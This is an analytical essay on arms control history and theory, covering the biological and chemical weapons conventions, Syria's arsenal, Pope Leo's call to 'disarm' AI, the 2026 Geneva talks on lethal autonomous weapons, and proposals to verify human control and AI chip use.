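The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban possession of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The convention also bans equipment for using them as weapons and gave members nine months to destroy what they had.

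The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a tank that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided it did not need the weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation Meselson at first thought plausible. In 1992, after President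 Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, including Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek. He wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has suggested that US intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Defensive research may have encouraged it too, since American scientists continued to study some of the same diseases. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* required an annual review of this research, but the review could not reassure the Soviet Union because it was internal.

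From 1995 to 2001 negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft. Meselson puts much of the blame on the American drug industry's trade association, which opposed factory visits. As far as he knows, it did not ask any chief executives for their views. Roy Vagelos of the drug company Merck told him the firm would have welcomed inspectors, because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, not its factories. But a government can also hide weapons work in a research laboratory. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records and scientific papers, but people would still have to inspect the laboratories.

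### Did the renunciation make the United States less safe?

After the renunciation, the Soviet Union had a growing biological arsenal and the United States had none. This mattered only as far as American biological weapons would have added to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation would have been so destructive that the threat of it could deter a germ attack even if Moscow thought retaliation unlikely. An American biological arsenal would have made a difference only if Moscow had considered a nuclear response almost impossible and a biological one fairly likely. Moscow might conceivably have believed this about a small, deniable attack on crops, but not about an attack on American cities.

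The Soviet stocks were dangerous even if nobody meant to use them, because leaked smallpox could have spread around the world. An American arsenal would not have prevented such a leak, and it would have created a risk of leaks in the United States.

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons depends on American restraint influencing other countries. Suppose keeping biological weapons is worth only 1 unit to the United States, because it already has nuclear ones, but keeping them raises the chance that each of twenty hostile states follows its example from 5% to 10%. If each new biological power harms the United States by 2 units, the expected harm from keeping the weapons is 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2 units. This exceeds their value, so renunciation is the better choice. If the other states ignore the American example, the United States loses 1 unit by renouncing the weapons and gains nothing.

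The record since 1969 partly supports this argument. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, and South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s. But few states are known to have tried to acquire biological weapons, although they are far cheaper than nuclear ones. The renunciation probably did not make the United States much less safe, since the Soviet programme was older than the convention and Moscow did not believe that the Americans had ended theirs.

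### Disarmament by replacement

Williams, who directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, theorizes that a state can decide to give up a weapon after a new capability takes over its missions and the weapon loses its strategic value. Her examples include crossbows, cavalry and dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century. She examines zeppelins and offensive biological weapons in more detail.

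German airships began bombing Britain in January 1915 and killed more than 500 people. By late 1916 British pilots were using incendiary bullets to ignite the airships' hydrogen, and Germany increasingly turned to bomber aeroplanes. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep any airships. Aeroplanes replaced the zeppelin as a bomber, but the case provides little evidence about voluntary disarmament, because Germany had lost the war. Other countries stopped planning to bomb cities from airships even though no treaty required them to.

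Biological weapons are a harder test. Nuclear weapons had replaced them as a means of killing on a vast scale, and Britain also abandoned offensive biological work in the 1950s, after it acquired the bomb. Nixon's other choices in 1969 support Williams too, because he kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using and gave up biological weapons, which they were not using.

But replacement cannot explain the timing. The United States had nuclear weapons for 24 years before it renounced biological ones, and it built much of its biological arsenal during those years. The Soviet Union fits the theory even less well, because by the late 1970s it had about as many nuclear weapons as the United States and was still expanding its biological programme. Having a replacement seems to make disarmament easier but not to be enough to cause it.

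The argument also risks being circular. If the only sign that a state no longer valued a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, no case could contradict the theory. The evidence has to come from before the decision, and in 1969 it was mixed. Officers doubted that germs would be useful on a battlefield, but the trials had succeeded and the Joint Chiefs disliked giving up any weapon. The United States probably placed a low value on biological weapons, rather than none.

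### The case for stigma

The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald give more weight to norms. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited military value explains why governments singled it out, since high explosives also cause terrible injuries. He traced the norm partly to a historical accident at the 1899 Hague conference, where several states banned shells designed to spread poison gas before any army had them. Armies still used gas widely in the First World War, but later campaigners could describe it as a weapon that civilised states had already rejected.

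Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that a similar norm helped to stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. The taboo applies to using nuclear weapons and not to owning them, so it explains restraint better than it explains disarmament. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope to extend the stigma to possession.

The two explanations are hard to separate because stigma can also make a weapon less useful, for instance when allies cannot be seen to use it. In the 1960s West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored there. Meselson recalls two objections. Washington did not want an ally to start chemical warfare on its own during a war with Russia, and people still remembered Auschwitz.

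### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, and Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to assist the negotiators. Meselson thinks the industry wanted to improve its reputation after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) turned many people against pesticides.

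On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of stockpiles that its members had declared. According to the American broadcaster VOA, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

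Replacement partly explains this. VOA calls the American stockpile obsolete, and in 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the old weapons as part of a plan to buy new ones that were safer to store. But by 1991 the United States had agreed to give up the new ones too if the convention took effect. Military value alone is also a poor explanation for why the United States spent more than thirty years destroying its weapons and let foreign inspectors watch, when it could have left obsolete ones to rust. The treaty and the danger of leaks better explain that effort.

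Interests explain more about the countries that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. All but South Sudan have long faced hostile neighbours with powerful armed forces.

### Syria gives up part of its arsenal

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, with rockets containing the nerve agent sarin. They killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, though other estimates are lower. Conventional weapons had already killed far more people in Syria without prompting American air strikes, but after Ghouta the United States threatened to attack. Within weeks Bashar al-Assad's government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction.

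Stigma explains why the United States came close to war over this weapon but not others, while Assad gave way because of the threat of force. He then hid part of the programme and kept using chemical weapons, which supports Williams. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reports that the OPCW found his forces had used sarin and chlorine, which his government denied. Price's theory can explain the denials, since a government has no reason to hide conduct that brings no shame or penalty, but the stigma did not stop the attacks.

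Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and the new government amended Syria's declaration the following month. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Defence24 reports that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised since 2014 were still unresolved. The new government has since handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors had known for years that the old declaration was incomplete, but they could not find most of what was missing until the government changed.

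Russia's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a strong norm. It finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2017, but Arnold and Mauroni (2026) write in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that it continues to use chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. The gas can drive soldiers out of trenches, so a weapon that had seemed obsolete became useful again when trench warfare returned. Arnold and Mauroni also warn that China's armed forces are fundamentally rethinking biological warfare. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, expects the chemical and biological agreements to disappear next unless supporters of arms control change course quickly.

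### What might replace nuclear weapons?

Williams suggests that nuclear weapons could also be replaced by advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents, or a capability developed by a "helpful" AI agent. Each might take over some of the functions that make nuclear weapons valuable, such as deterring attacks, conferring prestige and destroying deeply buried targets.

Conventional weapons are already taking over the last of these. In June 2025 the United States used conventional bombs against Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, although analysts disputed how much damage they did. Conventional weapons are still far less suited to threatening a whole society with destruction.

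Replacing nuclear weapons with synthetic biological agents would reverse the change of 1969. The 1972 convention bans such agents however a state makes them, but it has no inspectors to enforce the ban. These agents would also revive Meselson's fear, because if they were cheap enough to replace one country's nuclear arsenal, many other countries might be able to acquire them.

An AI-designed capability is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows what it would be. Governments can ban a weapon before it exists, as they did with gas shells in 1899, but they broke that ban under the pressures of the First World War.

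Williams warns that the successors could be more usable, less humane and increasingly outside human control. A more usable weapon might make threats more believable but do more harm overall. Suppose leaders would use nuclear weapons in one crisis in 1,000, causing 1,000 units of damage each time, but would use the successor in one crisis in 20, causing 100 units. The expected damage per crisis would rise from 1 unit to 5, even though each use would do a tenth as much harm.

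She therefore wants disarmament talks to cover possible successors to nuclear weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could discuss these successors in their existing dialogue, and the United States could work with the private companies developing the technology. If she is right that states rarely give up weapons they value, limits will be easier to agree on before any armed force depends on a successor. But at that stage governments will know less about what they are limiting, and a rival that expects to lead in the technology will have a reason to delay an agreement.

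## The call to disarm AI and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Limits on autonomous weapons may soon become harder to agree on. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", and the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons considered negotiating binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November the parties settled for two more years of work on a text that may never become binding.

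### Leo's case against an armed peace

*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is Pope Leo's first encyclical, a papal letter that ranks among the highest forms of Catholic teaching. It is mainly about AI and human dignity, but its fifth chapter deals with war.

Leo says many people wrongly believe that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security. He considers the nuclear ban treaty an important step that may remain symbolic because the major nuclear powers reject it. He partly blames their refusal for the belief, but the belief is decades older than the treaty. Deterrence could work even if his claim is right. Nuclear weapons could have prevented some wars without being indispensable, since most countries neither have them nor rely on another country's. Leo prefers diplomacy and stronger international institutions, but he does not show how these would restrain rivals such as India and Pakistan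 in a crisis.

He also argues that an armed equilibrium becomes more fragile as armed groups and battlefields multiply. The better reason to think so is that threats work poorly against an attacker nobody can identify. In the earlier example with a gain of 10 and a punishment of 100, a threat deters only if the attacker thinks punishment is more than 10% likely. If the victim is certain to retaliate but has only an 8% chance of finding out who attacked, the threat fails. Leo mentions this uncertainty when discussing cyberattacks, and adds that it makes a mistaken or excessive response more likely. The number of possible wars is weaker evidence. Two nuclear powers form one pair that could go to war and nine form 36, but most of those pairs have no serious quarrel.

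Leo thinks AI lowers the threshold for violence by making conflict faster and more impersonal. Lin-Greenberg's wargames only partly support this, because players were more willing to shoot down a drone but responded more mildly to losing one. Leo's moral objection does not depend on such evidence. He holds that a decision to kill requires conscience and personal responsibility, which a machine lacks however accurate it is. He therefore wants people to keep effective control over lethal force, and investigators to be able to reconstruct how each decision was made.

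### What he means by disarming AI

"To disarm does not mean rejecting technology," Leo writes, "but preventing it from dominating humanity." He wants to free AI from monopolies and end what he considers an economic as well as military race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets.

Leo's call to disarm AI is broader than disarmament in the usual sense because it covers commercial rivalry, and vaguer because it doesn't specify a weapon to destroy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May, he compared his appeal to the Church's work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

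On 30 October Pope Leo made a more specific request to governments, urging the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

### Can a state defend itself and still disarm?

Leo keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense" but calls just-war theory outdated, because people have used it to justify any kind of war. The theory permits fighting only under certain conditions, such as that it is a last resort and is proportionate to the wrong.

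A defender of the theory could reply that misuse does not refute it. Telling real self-defence from a pretext requires conditions like the theory's, and Leo relies on several of them, including last resort, proportionality and the protection of civilians. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* notes that the Second Vatican Council distinguished between defending a people and subjugating other nations. Leo may be rejecting the loose use of the theory more than its content. In a note, he quotes his predecessor Francis, who warned that people had stretched the right of self-defence to cover even preventive attacks.

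Realists, who expect states to put their own security first, could object that a right to self-defence means little without weapons ready in advance. A country that buys air defences to protect its cities is also practising deterrence by denial. Leo's argument is therefore stronger against threats to destroy whole societies than against deterrence in general.

AI makes the allowance for self-defence harder to apply. If an invader jams the radio links between drones and their pilots, the defender may have to choose between drones that no longer work and drones that attack without further orders. A rule requiring human control would restrict the defender as much as the invader.

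Leo answers realists by calling it irresponsible to accept war as inevitable. But he also wants a "healthy realism" that starts from states' interests and fears and includes "verifiable guarantees". By that standard, a ban on AI weapons should depend on whether anyone can verify compliance.

### Three years of drafting

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014.

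From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts spent thirty days in formal meetings on draft rules. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the result to a preparatory meeting in September, and a transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires human judgement and control. It also lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable, but does not settle whether the rules should be binding.

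Reaching consensus required concessions. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had urged states not to weaken the draft's definition and prohibitions. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

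### The November conference

Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year. Press accounts describe the main positions as follows:

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| For binding rules soon | The seven sponsors and others, about 100 in all |
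| Open to a new protocol | China, Iran and Ukraine, among others |
| For a non-binding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey |
| Against the proposed treaty talks | The United States, Russia and Israel |

In a United Nations (2025) working paper, France and Germany joined a group of states that declared themselves ready to negotiate "an instrument". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate had risen from over 40 to over 70 by March 2026. An instrument need not be a treaty, so some of these states may have had quite different outcomes in mind.

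The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. If each were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, there would be a 28% chance that all would accept it (0.99^128). In practice states influence each other, and a government is less likely to object if it would be alone. Russia was willing to object, and according to The Insider it delayed the discussions by first challenging the participation of the European Union and campaign groups. Unnamed diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling deliberately, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

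The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Conference president Julien Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the compromise "pushing the can down the road", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

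The new mandate improves on open-ended discussion because it sets a date for a recommendation, but any state that refused a treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028.

Supporters have other routes to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, under which 65 parties are enough to bring about a negotiating conference. The UN General Assembly could also start talks, and in October 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for an instrument. Either route could produce a treaty without Russia's consent, but neither could make Russia join it, and the nuclear ban treaty has the same limitation.

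### The opponents' reasons

At the September meeting, Russia said that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also called discussion outside the convention counterproductive. Keeping the talks within the convention benefits Russia because the consensus rule gives it a veto there.

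In a 2018 working paper for the experts, the United States developed the humanitarian argument, saying that autonomous functions could make munitions destroy themselves if they miss, help commanders notice civilians, and aim more accurately than people do. A 2023 Pentagon directive required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not define what was appropriate. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Americans said at the November conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but would not commit to a binding treaty.

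Greater accuracy would reduce the harm from each strike but not necessarily from a war. If crews mistakenly hit civilians in 10% of 100 strikes, there are 10 such mistakes. If a machine halves the error rate but is so cheap and safe to use that commanders order 300 strikes, there are 15. Leo's worry about a lower threshold for violence matters most here, and nobody yet has good data on how autonomy changes the number of attacks.

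Existing law applies to every weapon, so the argument that it is enough is partly right. But commanders can obey the duty to spare civilians only if they can predict roughly what a weapon will do. Anews explains in a guide to the dispute that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to limit other autonomous weapons. Russia rejects such specific rules, but without them each government would judge for itself whether its controls were adequate.

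In its September statement, Britain asked for a mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus among the experts, and did not mention a treaty. The best argument for this approach is that rules are of little use if the main military powers stay out, although a weak text that they accept might change nothing either.

China told the same meeting that it wanted a mutually acceptable mandate. Its openness to a protocol may commit it to little, because few armies would want the weapons it has called unacceptable. In a 2022 working paper, China described these as autonomous weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop after launch and that killed indiscriminately.

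### Why AI is hard to disarm

The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers a device built for one purpose, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many devices. Software that helps a delivery drone avoid pedestrians can be modified to help an armed drone find them, and no government will give up image recognition.

Software is also easy to copy and change. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch American and Soviet missiles being cut up and know that those missiles were gone. If they watched a targeting program being deleted, they could not tell whether someone had kept a copy. Baruch thought that a state seizing an atomic plant might need a year to build a bomb, but a state with 50,000 remotely piloted drones might make them autonomous with an overnight update, leaving other states almost no time to respond.

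An observer also cannot see whether a person or the drone chose the target. The same drone can attack under a pilot's control or on its own, and the wreckage may look identical. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an attack. Chemical weapons differ because inspectors can find traces of sarin long after an attack.

Even a perfect ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI. The Geneva text concerns the laws of war, and its main purpose is to protect people once a war has begun. It would not cover software that finds missile submarines or a chatbot that advises a president. A weapon that spared every civilian could also still threaten a rival's nuclear launchers.

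In one way, though, AI weapons are easier to limit than nuclear ones. Twenty hidden autonomous drones could not decide a war against a disarmed country the way twenty hidden nuclear warheads could. By Jervis's test of how badly a state would suffer if others cheated, governments could accept weaker checks on small violations, though they would still need protection against the sudden conversion of a whole fleet.

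### How inspectors could check human control

Inspectors could verify some limits without seeing any code. For example, a state could promise not to build armed drones that exceed a certain size or can fly for more than an hour, and inspectors could check the batteries and fuel tanks. A short flight time also limits how far a drone can stray from the place its operator intended.

Inspecting the software would be much less reliable. If 1% of a state's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But they would find none if the state waited until they left to install the software.

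In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed keeping evidence of human control for each attack. A version of their idea would work like this:

1. The weapon system records what the operator saw, who gave the order and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, which would change if anyone altered the record.
3. The state sends the code to an international body straight away but keeps the record secret.
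4. If another country questions the attack, the state hands over that one record, and the body checks it against the code.

This would reveal much less than opening the software to inspectors, so it would ease the conflict between catching violations and protecting secrets, which blocked many earlier agreements. It would also provide some of the accountability that Leo asks for. But the code shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. A state could feed the system false information from the start or attack with weapons it had never declared. A genuine record also could not show that the operator had thought about the decision, since someone who approves 120 targets an hour has thirty seconds for each.

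### What AI chips could prove

Checks on computer chips are more promising for the largest AI systems, which take thousands of specialised chips to train. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would sample the chips and test whether the recorded runs could have produced the fingerprints. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock.

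Sampling makes this practical. If a forbidden training run used 10,000 of a country's million chips, inspectors who examined 460 of the million at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

Hardware-enabled guarantees go further by building the rules into the equipment. In a design that James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described in 2025, a secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a casing that detects tampering. The processor could confirm that a job complied with agreed rules, or block one that did not, without showing a foreign government the model or its data. States could update the rules by agreement as the technology changed. Such a system might give states the view of rivals' projects that mutual sabotage requires but cannot provide.

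The two sides would first have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. To the country buying it, a chip that can block forbidden work looks much like one that a rival could switch off in a war. Designing the chips jointly and opening the blueprints to inspection would help, but each side would also need to know that the factory had followed the blueprints. A government with good laboratories might eventually defeat the casing, and millions of existing chips have no such device.

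Even trustworthy chips would fail to detect most autonomous weapons. Engineers can use a few ordinary graphics cards to train a program that recognises tanks, then run it on a cheap processor inside a drone. A developer could also train a large model legally, copy it to unmonitored machines and adapt it for war there. The chips could record how much computing a project used much more easily than they could reveal what the finished model was for.

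Progress in software would weaken the checks on large models too. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, as assumed earlier for secret training sites, the run that took 10,000 chips would take about 41 after five years. The same sample of 460 chips would then have about a 2% chance of including one of them. Inspectors could keep up for a while by checking more chips and lowering the size threshold for dangerous runs, but each reduction would bring more hospitals, universities and ordinary companies under inspection.
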